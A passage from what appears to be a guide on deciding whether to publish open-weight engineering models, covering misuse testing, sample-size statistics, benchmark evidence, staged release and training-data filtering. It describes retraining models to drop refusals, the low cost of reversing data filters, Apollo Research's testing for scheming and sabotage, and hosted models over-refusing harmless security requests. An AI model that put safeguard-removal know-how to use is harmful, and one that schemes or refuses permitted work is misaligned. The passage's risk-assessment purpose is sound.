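METR was less satisfied with how OpenAI decided what the scores meant. It asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High", and OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed its account before publication and had one reference removed, although METR says its conclusions did not change. Transformer's complaint that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight seems fair, even though outsiders improved the tests. A small team can avoid this problem at no cost by writing down its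 thresholds before testing and showing them to the reviewers.

METR notes that the threat model in OpenAI's study did not cover, for example, a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result. An engineering team that fine-tunes gpt-oss and uploads its version is in much the same position, so it cannot cite OpenAI's study as evidence that its own model is safe.

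### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines published two general models, Inkling (975 billion weights) and Inkling-Small (276 billion). Neither was at the frontier, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether the models would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also asked whether their ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

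The company tested internally for dangerous knowledge and skills in fields such as chemistry, biology and hacking, and for general misuse, including by models that operate tools. It also tested harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages, pairing each with a similar but harmless request. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the model's rules, Handshake AI covered conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous technical abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also ran its tests of dangerous abilities on variants of both models that it had made to comply with harmful requests. The results of all these tests were in line with those of other open-weight models, and the company published the weights.

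Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports results on FORTRESS, a public safety test that includes both harmful and harmless requests. On the harmful requests, where a higher score is safer, Inkling scored 78.0%, and other open models ranged from 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 77.6% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%. On the harmless requests, however, Fable 5 scored only 55.1%, while Inkling scored 95.9%. These scores describe the models as published, and Thinking Machines says that refusals cannot be a durable safeguard in an open model.

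The Inkling model card gives no scores for the variants that complied, and neither does Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, remarked that the first card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. Thinking Machines' conclusion is plausible, because several open models already scored higher than Inkling on general tests, but outsiders can't check it from the published results. The company's worst-case test was also milder than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained its variants to comply, whereas OpenAI also tried to make its model better at the dangerous tasks. The Inkling test therefore measured what the model already knew, which is less than what someone could teach it.

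### How many tasks are enough

Return to the milling model, which solved 44 of 100 tasks while the best open alternative solved 46. It looks slightly worse, so publishing it seems to add nothing. But another 100 tasks would have given somewhat different scores, and the standard error measures how much the difference between the models would typically vary. With n tasks per model and scores p₁ and p₂, it is

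√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The standard error of the difference is √(0.44 × 0.56/100 + 0.46 × 0.54/100), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −16 to +12 points. The test has not ruled out that the specialised model is 10 points better.

Adding tasks narrows the range slowly, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. To reduce the margin to 5 percentage points, the team needs n = (1.96/0.05)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.46 × 0.54), or about 760 tasks per model.

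| Tasks per model | Standard error | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 points | −16 to +12 |
| 300 | 4.1 points | −10 to +6 |
| 760 | 2.6 points | −7 to +3 |
| 100, compared task by task | 4.5 points | −11 to +7 |

The last row shows a method that needs fewer tasks, which is to give both models the same ones. The formula above is for unrelated scores, but models that attempt the same tasks will usually succeed and fail on many of the same ones. Suppose both solve 35 tasks, the specialised model alone solves 9, the alternative alone solves 11, and neither solves the other 45. The scores are still 44% and 46%, but only the 20 tasks on which the models disagree add uncertainty, so the standard error falls to √((0.09 + 0.11 − 0.02²)/100), about 4.5 points. A 5-point margin then takes about 310 tasks instead of 760. The reduction depends on how often the models agree, which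 the team will know only after running the test.

Before testing, the team should decide how large a gain would change its decision, then check whether the upper end of the range of plausible gains falls below that figure. With a threshold of 10 points, the plain 100-task test fails and the task-by-task version passes. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a test with very few tasks will almost always produce one.

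These ranges account only for chance in which tasks the team wrote. If the tasks are a poor proxy for making counterfeit brackets, a result from 760 of them will be precise but won't show how much the model helps someone make the brackets. Randomised trials with people come closer to measuring real uplift, but they cost far more.

### The objection that small increases add up

If developers compare each release only with the models already available, risk can build up gradually, as described earlier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and rejects judging open-weight releases only against earlier ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts such comparisons with the practice of most mature safety-critical industries, which judge the total remaining risk against fixed criteria.

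Noisy tests make the problem worse. Suppose five successive releases are each truly 8 points better than the last. In a plain 100-task test, each would usually look like a tie, since 8 points is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. If all five looked like ties, the best open score would rise from 46% to 86% without any publisher reporting an increase.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that the safety policies of at least six large AI companies mention rivals' models as a possible reason to adjust precautions. They doubt that an aircraft manufacturer could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also argue that a company can rarely know enough about a rival's abilities or safeguards to make the comparison.

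That last argument is much weaker for open weights. Anyone can download the rival model and run the same tests on it, and its safeguards hardly matter because users can remove them. Their concern that two models may do more harm together than either could alone does apply. A specialised milling model might plan a job poorly but do one step of it very well, and a misuser could pair it with a large general model that does the planning. The team should test that combination too and compare it with the general model alone.

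The main reply to the objection is that withholding a model no better than one already available for download protects almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that comparing new models with those already available can allow "risk creep", but notes that a fixed historical standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others release models with weaker safeguards.

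The reply works when the new model is no better, but it does not excuse a series of small gains. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models. A team can easily report both baselines. Comparing the model with handbooks and a search engine shows how dangerous the field has become, and comparing it with the best open model shows whether this release adds to the danger. If the first difference is large and growing, the team should accept only a smaller increase over the best open model. Wallace and colleagues similarly warned, about their own method, that open releases need to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

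### What a small engineering group can afford

Tse and colleagues recommend intensive testing and outside audits for models that surpass the best closed ones, and only a simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier. Most engineering models qualify for the simplified evaluation based on their general ability. But a modest nuclear engineering model could still be more capable in its own field than any other downloadable model.

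Computing is the cheap part of this testing. Fine-tuning Nvidia's 7-billion-weight chip model took about 90 processor-hours, which would cost $270 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A small team can therefore give competing models the same worst-case training as its own, which OpenAI could not manage for its study. The base model is the most useful one to retrain, since a misuser could start from it without waiting for the release. Suppose the milling model scores 44% and its base 30%, and the same extra training on proxy tasks raises them to 55% and 51%. The milling model's advantage for a determined misuser would then shrink from 14 points to 4.

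Labour costs much more. If an engineer can write and check ten good tasks a day, 300 tasks take 30 working days and 760 take 76. Public benchmarks are free but may already be in the training data. For a model in a low-risk field, 100 tasks compared task by task may be enough. The team should keep the non-refusing and retrained versions on its own machines and delete them after testing. OpenAI did not publish its versions either.

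Two or three specialists from outside the team could each spend a day reviewing the harm statement, a sample of the tasks and the thresholds. At least one should know the field well enough to judge whether the proxies resemble the real difficulty. A retired plant engineer or someone from a customer's security department might do this better than an AI researcher.

This modest version of testing is unsuitable for a model that could help with nuclear materials or attacks on infrastructure. Designing good proxy tests for these risks may require knowledge that the team lacks or may not lawfully share, so it needs a national laboratory or government body to run the tests. Without that help, the team has no evidence about the risk, and it should not count a clean result on easy questions as a pass.

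A pass also applies only to the version the team tested. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the training method, the tools the model can use or the form of release. For a small team, that means rerunning the tests on the final file before uploading it, even if the only change since the last test was another batch of training documents.

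## What is known about engineering models and misuse

Outside evidence helps a team judge whether the few results from its own misuse test are plausible. In most of the studies below, a researcher measures a model's ability by giving it an engineering task and checking the answer. Such a score cannot measure uplift, which depends on what a person does with the model's help, but it can show when uplift is likely to be small. A specialised model that does no better than a general model already available on public hubs gives a misuser almost nothing new.

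### How well general models already do engineering

The broadest test is the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026). It divides nine fields, including civil, chemical and aerospace engineering, into 55 subdomains, and combines each subdomain with seven kinds of request, such as a calculation or a design, and three levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote 50 questions with answers for each of the 1,155 combinations, 57,750 in all.

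The team tested seven models on about a tenth of the records, and three other language models scored the answers out of five. GPT-5 averaged 4.48, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 4.30, close to the 4.31 of Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet 4. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.96 and failed 17.8% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5. Every model did worst on design.

No engineer checked the reference answers. Naser and colleagues argue that few are wrong, because the three strongest models all did poorly on only 1.7% of the questions. Their argument doesn't rule out mistakes that the strong models share with GPT-5 Mini, so the high scores are better evidence of textbook fluency than of sound engineering.

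Tests that run the answer through a simulator are harder to pass. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine areas, from control systems to analogue chips. A program simulates each design and checks it against the requirements. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4% of the time, and no model completed any analogue-chip task. When o3 could see its simulation results and try again, it passed almost 60% of a 71-task subset after ten rounds. Current models would probably do much better. The gain from repeated feedback matters for misuse testing, because a person with simulation software can do the same.

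*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) compares 32 open-weight models with two hosted ones on the MecEng benchmark. In each of its 84 tasks, a model must turn a written description of a mechanism into a working simulation, which a program compares with an expert's version. On mechanisms with rigid parts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 91.4% of the time. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which can run on one desktop graphics card, reached 86.0% when it reasoned before answering. On mechanisms with parts that bend, their success rates fell to 65.4% and 52.1% respectively. The team estimates that open models match the hosted models' results six to twelve months later.

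The eight best open models also produced simulations that ran but were wrong in about 17% of the rigid-part tasks. An engineer might notice an error such as a wheel with the wrong mass, but a beginner probably would not.

ERI leaves out nuclear engineering. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, covers it with 1,239 questions drawn from one standard textbook. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored highest at 79.2%, just ahead of the hosted GPT-5.4 at 78.9%. On the calculations alone, gpt-oss-120b led by 79% to 72%. About 60% of the questions are yes-or-no, so pure guessing would score roughly 30% on the whole test.

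| Test | What the model must do | Best hosted model | Best downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERI | Answer written questions | 4.48 out of 5 | 4.30 out of 5 |
| EngDesign | Produce a design that passes simulation | 34.4% | 25.5% (tasks without images) |
| MecEng, rigid parts | Build a simulation of a mechanism | 91.4% | 86.0% |
| MecEng, flexible parts | Build the parts and the simulation | 65.4% | 52.1% |
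| NuclearQAv2 | Answer textbook questions | 78.9% | 79.2% |

Models do less well when they have to operate engineering software themselves. In *EngiWorld* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 45.1 on computer-aided design, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.6, and no other model exceeded 26.2. On computer-aided manufacturing, where software turns a finished design into instructions for a machine tool, no model exceeded 12.5. There were only 16 manufacturing tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain, but every model scored lowest on them.

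### How much specialisation adds

Two recent projects allow a direct comparison with current general models. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an openly released model with 27 billion weights for chip engineering. The team fine-tuned four specialist models, for knowledge, code, images and tool use, and then trained one model to imitate them. That model averaged 64.2% on 12 tests of hardware code, 15 points above a general model of the same size. Its lead was 17.2 points on a tool-use test that the team wrote itself and 0.6 points on PCB-Bench, an existing test of circuit-board understanding.

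*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 330 materials science problems drawn from current research, some of it unpublished, in which a model must work out what an experiment found. The researchers trained an open-weight Qwen model further on materials texts, which raised its score from 36.7% to 55.4%, about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53.7%. They used the benchmark to guide the training, which may have inflated the Qwen model's score somewhat.

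Both versions of the Qwen model scored about 95% on an older exam-based materials test, so the training appeared to have added nothing. A publisher who checks for new abilities with an easy benchmark could miss a harmful one in the same way.

The next table sets these results beside those for ChipLingo, the chip-tool model described earlier. All scores are percentages.

| Specialised model and test | General model of the same size | Specialised model | Strong general model anyone can download | Best hosted model tested |
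|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micius-Flash, circuit boards | 80.0 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Micius-Flash, circuit diagrams | 66.8 | 72.4 | 66.8 | Below 66.8 |
| Chen and colleagues' model, materials research | 36.7 | 55.4 | 47.6 | 53.7 |
| ChipLingo (8 billion weights), chip tools | 26.9 | 59.7 | 56.3 | 72.4 |

Specialisation added between 0.6 and 33 points over a general model of the same size, and between 0.6 and 8 points over a strong model that anyone can download. The comparison that applies to a misuser depends partly on their hardware. The strong general models in the materials and chip-tool rows need a server, so a person who wants to work privately on a laptop gains more from the small specialised model than the narrower range suggests. Someone willing to rent a hosted copy of the large model gains less from the specialised model, though the host may log their use.

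Results for Verilog are less favourable to small specialised models. *Veri-Sure* (2026) reports that these models often write valid code but fail the harder tasks much more often than large general models, and that fine-tuning alone is unlikely to close the gap. *VeriInteresting* (2026) likewise finds that size is the main influence on how well a locally run model writes Verilog. The specialised models in that study also changed rank between two tests, which may mean that some had adapted to the style of one test.

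*Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026) compared 32 models on 202 Verilog tasks, checking whether each design worked in simulation and whether it could be turned into hardware. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first. Open models often failed early because their code had missing pieces or used constructs that only work in simulation. The study links these failures to the models' training data, so better data might fix them.

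Some makers of specialised models never compare them with a general model fine-tuned on the same data. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a model trained only on 60,000 synthetic examples of how rotating shafts bend. The team acknowledges that it did not make this comparison and had no expert assess the answers, so it is unclear from the results whether the specialised design added anything.

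### Chip design

In chip design, a careless user might accept a circuit with a security weakness, or a malicious employee might ask a model to help hide a deliberate fault. The chip scores above measure whether a circuit works and, in the synthesis study, how large and fast it is. Simulation checks that a circuit does what its specification requires, but it usually misses anything extra the circuit does, because nobody wrote a test for it. A model could therefore write insecure circuits whether it scores 64% or 94% on these benchmarks.

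The closest evidence on misuse is the VeriLeaky experiment, in which a fine-tuned model leaked private designs, but it shows nothing about sabotage. A team could fairly easily measure how often its model introduces weaknesses by accident. It would give its model and the base model the same specifications, then ask a reviewer to count the weaknesses in each circuit without knowing which model wrote it.

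Deliberate sabotage also requires access to a design that will be manufactured. Most people with that access are chip engineers who already know Verilog, so a model that writes ordinary circuits probably helps them little. A model that can help them hide a fault from colleagues could be more useful to them, and average scores on circuit writing don't measure this ability.

### Industrial control and hacking

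Better measurements exist for hacking, although most concern ordinary software. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate requests about each of 430 vulnerable programs: find and explain a flaw, demonstrate it, and turn it into a working attack. Three security experts rated how far each demonstration would take someone towards a real attack. The team counted explanations and low-rated demonstrations as safe to provide, and everything else as risky.

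Of the seven hosted models, five refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The open-weight models refused far fewer requests. Out of 1,290 each, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five and GLM 5.3 none. They completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results a program could check. The line between safe and risky is unclear, since pairs of experts agreed on how to classify a demonstration only 82% of the time.

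Of the hosted models' 5,614 refusals, 99.5% came from filters that the companies run around the models, and only 28 came from the models themselves. If one of those companies published its weights, the filters would stay on its servers. A publisher therefore cannot assume that a model's refusals as a hosted service are a good guide to how the downloaded model will behave.

The same team also measured how much a finished demonstration of a flaw helped two of the open models produce a working attack. With the most advanced demonstrations, DeepSeek's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27, and MiMo's from 21 to 26. The models worked alone, so these results do not measure how much a human attacker would gain.

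CyberDualEval draws on competition puzzles and public collections of flaws in ordinary software, and none of its four sources specialises in industrial control. An attacker who wants to disrupt a plant also has to understand the physical process and reach the plant's network. General models already supply much of the hacking knowledge. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cites tests by the US research organisation MITRE in which the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about hacking.

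A process-control model might add an understanding of the process to a general model that can already hack. On EngDesign's 18 control tasks, the general models of 2025 designed a satisfactory controller at most 36% of the time, so a specialised model had room to improve on them. A team should therefore test the two together on tasks in a simulated plant, supervised by someone who runs real plants.

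### Nuclear engineering, chemicals and materials

NuclearQAv2 gives fairly firm evidence that anyone can already download a model that matches the hosted models in the study on textbook nuclear knowledge. Releasing a model fine-tuned on public textbooks would therefore not add much unless it clearly beat gpt-oss-120b. However, Yuchi and colleagues tested no model specialised in nuclear engineering, and their questions do not cover the unpublished experience of people who run plants.

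That experience is the more serious concern. In 2024, NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter concluded that no existing model offered uplift over the open internet for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but that future models trained on confidential, proprietary or heavily curated data might. The first conclusion is too old to rely on because it describes models far weaker than today's. The second fits specialised engineering models rather well, because their makers usually curate the training data, which is sometimes confidential.

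In chemicals and materials, the measurements again concern useful work. FrontierMat's problems come from fields such as aerospace, semiconductors and nuclear fusion. A model that predicts experimental results could save any laboratory some failed attempts, including a laboratory run by people with bad intentions. How many it would save is doubtful, because each problem supplied a list of possible outcomes, which a real project does not have. On problems with several correct answers, 83% of the models' wrong responses endorsed a result that was not observed in the study. Somebody who trusted those answers would waste time and materials.

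A gain of 18.7 points on problems like these is still large enough to take seriously. The publisher of a materials model in a sensitive field should ask a specialist which of the improved abilities overlap with controlled technology, rather than rely on an average over the whole field.

### Aerospace and drones

Aerospace was among the hardest fields in ERI, especially for small models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.77 out of 5 in aerospace and 3.21 in industrial engineering, while GPT-5 scored above 4.3 in every field. A small base model therefore has more to gain from aerospace training than a large one. ERI's aerospace questions cover flight mechanics, propulsion, structures and similar subjects, with no separate category for drones.

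EngDesign's ten robotics tasks are the closest of these tests to drone engineering, and o3 at its higher reasoning setting passed 69% of them. The tasks are legitimate design work, so the score cannot show whether a model would help anyone misuse a drone. Small drones are consumer products, so people don't need a design model to get one. If a publisher is concerned about people modifying drones to cause harm, the useful comparison is between the model's help and what hobbyists already share openly, and the reviewer needs to know that community.

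### The trial with 153 novices

The most informative evidence on whether models help people comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Models of the same period did very well on written tests; in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for example, the retrained model beat experts on long written questions about biological threats. Models can evidently score well on written questions yet give novices little measurable help in the laboratory.

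The trial's finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a moderate effect. If the trial split its volunteers evenly and about half of each group succeeded, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.25/76 + 0.25/77), or about 8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 16 points either way. The interval would be narrower if success was rare, but the trial could still miss a real uplift of several points.

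The trial's result applies best to engineering work that depends on hands-on skill, such as welding or running a chemical process by feel. It applies less well where a machine does the skilled part. A computer-controlled mill follows its instructions exactly, so a beginner with good instructions may need much less manual skill than a beginner in a biology laboratory. The trial also tested novices using general models that are now well over a year old. It provides little evidence about trained engineers who lack one specific piece of knowledge, the people a specialised model is most likely to help.

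### What else a harmful project needs

NTIA points out that information may not be the highest barrier to making a weapon. Making one also requires materials, equipment and the expertise to use them. An engineering model can supply only some of these.

| What the project needs | Can an engineering model supply it? |
|---|---|
| Facts from public manuals and textbooks | Yes, but general models that anyone can download mostly do so already |
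| Unpublished know-how | Only if the training data contained it |
| Designs and calculations | Partly, with errors that a beginner may miss |
| Instructions for machines | Poorly so far, going by the EngiWorld scores |
| Testing | In simulation, if the user has the software; physical tests still need a workshop |
| Manual skill | Perhaps a little; the biology trial detected no significant gain |
| Materials, machines and access to a site | No |

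Almost everything a hacker needs is software, including a way to test the attack, so a model can do most of the work itself, as the open models did in CyberDualEval. By contrast, most harmful uses of mechanical, nuclear or chemical knowledge end in a physical step that no model performs.

A model matters most when it helps with the step most likely to fail. Suppose the counterfeit bracket workshop from the misuse test has a 90% chance of getting suitable metal, a 90% chance of copying the design, and a 20% chance of writing good machine instructions. If the steps are independent, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%. A model that makes the copying certain raises this only to 18%, while one that doubles the chance of good machine instructions to 40% raises it to 32%.

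Before testing, a team should ask people in the trade which step usually stops the person it has in mind, and build most of its test tasks around that step. For the milling model, that step is writing machine instructions, where every general model in EngiWorld scored lowest. A specialised model that writes them well could help more at that step than its average lead over general models suggests.

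## Choosing how far to open the model

After the legal checks and the misuse test, a team knows which documents it may publish, how the model scores on the tasks a misuser would need, and how uncertain those scores are. It must then choose one of the forms of access described earlier, from hosted use to open download. No regulator has written a rule for making this choice from those results. Two published proposals describe the general approach without specifying the thresholds, so a team has to set some of them itself.

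### Four questions to answer in order

1. Does a law, a contract or an owner forbid publishing anything in the training data?
2. How much better is this model than the best downloadable one at the step where the likely misuser usually fails?
3. Could the team leave the troublesome material out of the weights and still have a useful model?
4. What would legitimate users lose under a narrower form of access?

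A yes to question 1 rules out publishing those weights, and the team has to retrain without the material or get permission. Question 2 needs a threshold that the team wrote down before testing. Suppose it decided that a gain of 5 points would matter. The 95% range from the test then points to one of three outcomes:

| Range for the gain over the best open model | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
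| −6 to +3 points | A gain of 5 points is unlikely | Open download, if the law allows it |
| −2 to +9 points | The test cannot tell | Add tasks, or choose a narrower form for now |
| +8 to +19 points | The gain is almost certainly too large | Leave the ability out, or keep the weights private |

Small teams will often fall in the middle row, because getting a narrow range takes hundreds of tasks. A team that cannot run more tasks should choose the more restricted release, since it can open the weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

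Question 4 is there because narrower access excludes some users. A design firm that isn't allowed to send drawings to outside servers can't use a hosted model, so it needs at least licensed weights. A student with no budget can't afford licensed weights.

### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines, the company that published Inkling, proposes widening access to a model step by step. At each step, the developer picks the most open form of access that the evidence supports and uses what it learns to decide on the next. A release might begin with a small group sending requests to the developer's servers, widen to monitored use by the general public, and end with open weights. Hosted fine-tuning fits between plain hosted use and open weights.

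Thinking Machines gives each stage of release a purpose. Early hosted access lets defenders fix weaknesses before attackers get the model, as when Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few trusted organisations under Project Glasswing. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model into detection tools, and vetted safety researchers can study its internal workings. Monitored public use shows what kinds of misuse people attempt while the developer can still stop it. The company stresses that the sequence need not end with open weights, and that a model held back today may become safe to open once defences improve.

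It also admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes should halt progress, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish a fuller framework. Until then, a developer could follow the scheme and still open a model after only one week without problems.

A trial with no misuse is only limited evidence that misuse will be rare after release. Suppose 200 vetted engineers use a hosted model for three months and none of them misuses it. If a share p of users were misusers, the chance of seeing none among 200 would be (1 − p)^200, which is about 5% when p is 1.5%. The trial therefore cannot confidently rule out a misuse rate of 1.5%, which would mean 300 misusers among 20,000 later downloaders. The rate after release could be even higher, because the trial users passed a check and knew that the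 developer was watching. Trials are much better at finding mistakes and unexpected uses than at estimating misuse.

Giving defenders time also helps less in some engineering fields than in software. A software company can often patch a flaw within days, but a water company may run the same controller for ten or twenty years and might not be able to change much with six months' notice. A buyer of aircraft brackets, however, could tighten its inspections in that time. A team planning a staged release should name a specific defender and what that defender will do with the extra time, because if it cannot, the stage only delays the release. A stage of vetted downloads may also bring the weights under export rules that an open upload would avoid.

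### Sorting models into tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose matching access to the risk each model poses. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. They compare this with UK Biobank, which checks applicants who want to use its volunteers' health data and holds them to security standards. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that does not let them download the weights. Developers would withhold any model they could not release safely in one of these ways.

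They leave it to government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. They concede that formal international standards take too long to write and that the institutes have different priorities. They don't say how many tiers there should be or who counts as credentialed. They recommend using a safety case for the assessment, a document that states a precise claim about a model, gives the evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. A small team can write one in a page. For the milling model, the claim might be that a workshop without a machinist gains less than 5 points over the best open model.

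In Transformer, the same three authors acknowledge that applying the rules of medical databases to AI models would take careful new design. One difficulty is that database managers can share only the records a project needs, while a weights file contains everything the model learned. Anyone who wants to share part of a model has to separate that part before or during training.

### Filtering documents before training

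The best-known attempt to filter dangerous material out of a model's training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, but not others, they first removed biology documents that could bear on weapons.

A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In one version, a small classifier (a model trained to sort text) then checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

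The team measured the effect of filtering with a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to dangerous knowledge. Someone could score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not affect their scores on general tests.

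O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models in which developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid that suppression but did not weaken the effect of filtering.

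The filtered models could still use knowledge supplied in the prompt, and they answered questions about the relevant abstract well when the team included it. Suppression after training blocked this, but none of the defences held up when the team combined retraining with supplied documents. The team points out that a person can usually find a document that a search tool can find.

Rathi and Radford (2026) tested data filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it did as well as one trained with about one-thirtieth. Filtering had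 a larger effect on larger models, and it slightly reduced performance in biology.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical documents, then used some of them during training to push the model away from the subject. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Of all these, the protein models most resemble engineering models, because they are small and specialised and their makers usually publish the weights.

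| Study | Subject removed | Largest model | Retraining needed to restore the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology relevant to weapons | 6.9 billion weights | Still resisting after 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens |
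| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | 12 to 20 processor-hours, under $80 |

The figures of 305 million tokens and 0.1 million come from studies that measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, and a model with 1 billion weights has little medical knowledge even without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer particular questions. A model probably learns a field's vocabulary long before its facts.

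None of these amounts of retraining is expensive. Even the 2.1 million tokens are about 0.01% of the model's original training text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in processor time for someone who already had suitable texts. Getting the texts may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. Protein sequences are public, so filtering them gives little protection. For the same reason, an engineering team gains little from filtering out a public manual and much more from filtering out confidential records that a misuser can't get elsewhere.

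These studies trained their models from scratch, but an engineering team that fine-tunes somebody else's base model can filter only its own documents, and whatever the base model learned stays in the weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows mathematically that removing every harmful document ensures that the model learned nothing from those documents, but does not determine how quickly later training could teach it the same material.

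### When the sensitive knowledge is the useful knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues could remove 8% of their documents without visible harm because their general tests did not depend on them. Filtering does more harm to performance on closely related subjects. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained with filtering alone, the loss rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general questions. A higher loss means the model assigns a lower probability to the right answer.

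For an engineering model, the subject closely related to the unwanted one is usually what customers are paying for. A model for chemical plants that was trained without any text on runaway reactions cannot warn an operator that one is starting. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily. The 2026 review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that, on the evidence so far, filtering out a whole field of science or engineering seems to last, while filtering out a niche topic does not. This is a problem for engineering teams, because they want to keep the field and remove a niche within it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers do not yet understand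 which kinds of ability filtering works for.

Filtering also requires knowing which documents are sensitive. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data and let the unlabelled half through the filter. The model performed as well on the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training, so the filter had very little effect. A company archive full of unmarked drawings presents the same problem.

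The surest way to measure how much a filter hurts performance is to fine-tune the model twice, with and without the doubtful documents, and compare the two versions on the work customers need. For a small model, each run costs a few hundred dollars.

### Add-on files and search tools

A team can publish only its adapter, the small add-on file described earlier, and leave users to find the base model themselves. This is useful if the base model's terms make it awkward to pass on a full copy. However, anyone with the same base model can combine the two and get everything the adapter learned, so an adapter trained on plant records is about as sensitive as a complete model trained on them.

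Adapters become more useful when a team trains two, one on public documents to publish and one on sensitive documents to keep private. Roland and colleagues tried something similar with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They trained a separate adapter for each subject on top of a model that had seen none of them. Without the adapter for a subject, the model knew about as little of it as a filtered model did.

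Switching on several adapters at once generally made results worse, so a customer entitled to both adapters might do better with a single one trained on both sets of documents. Adapters can also learn less than full training does, as happened with ChipLingo.

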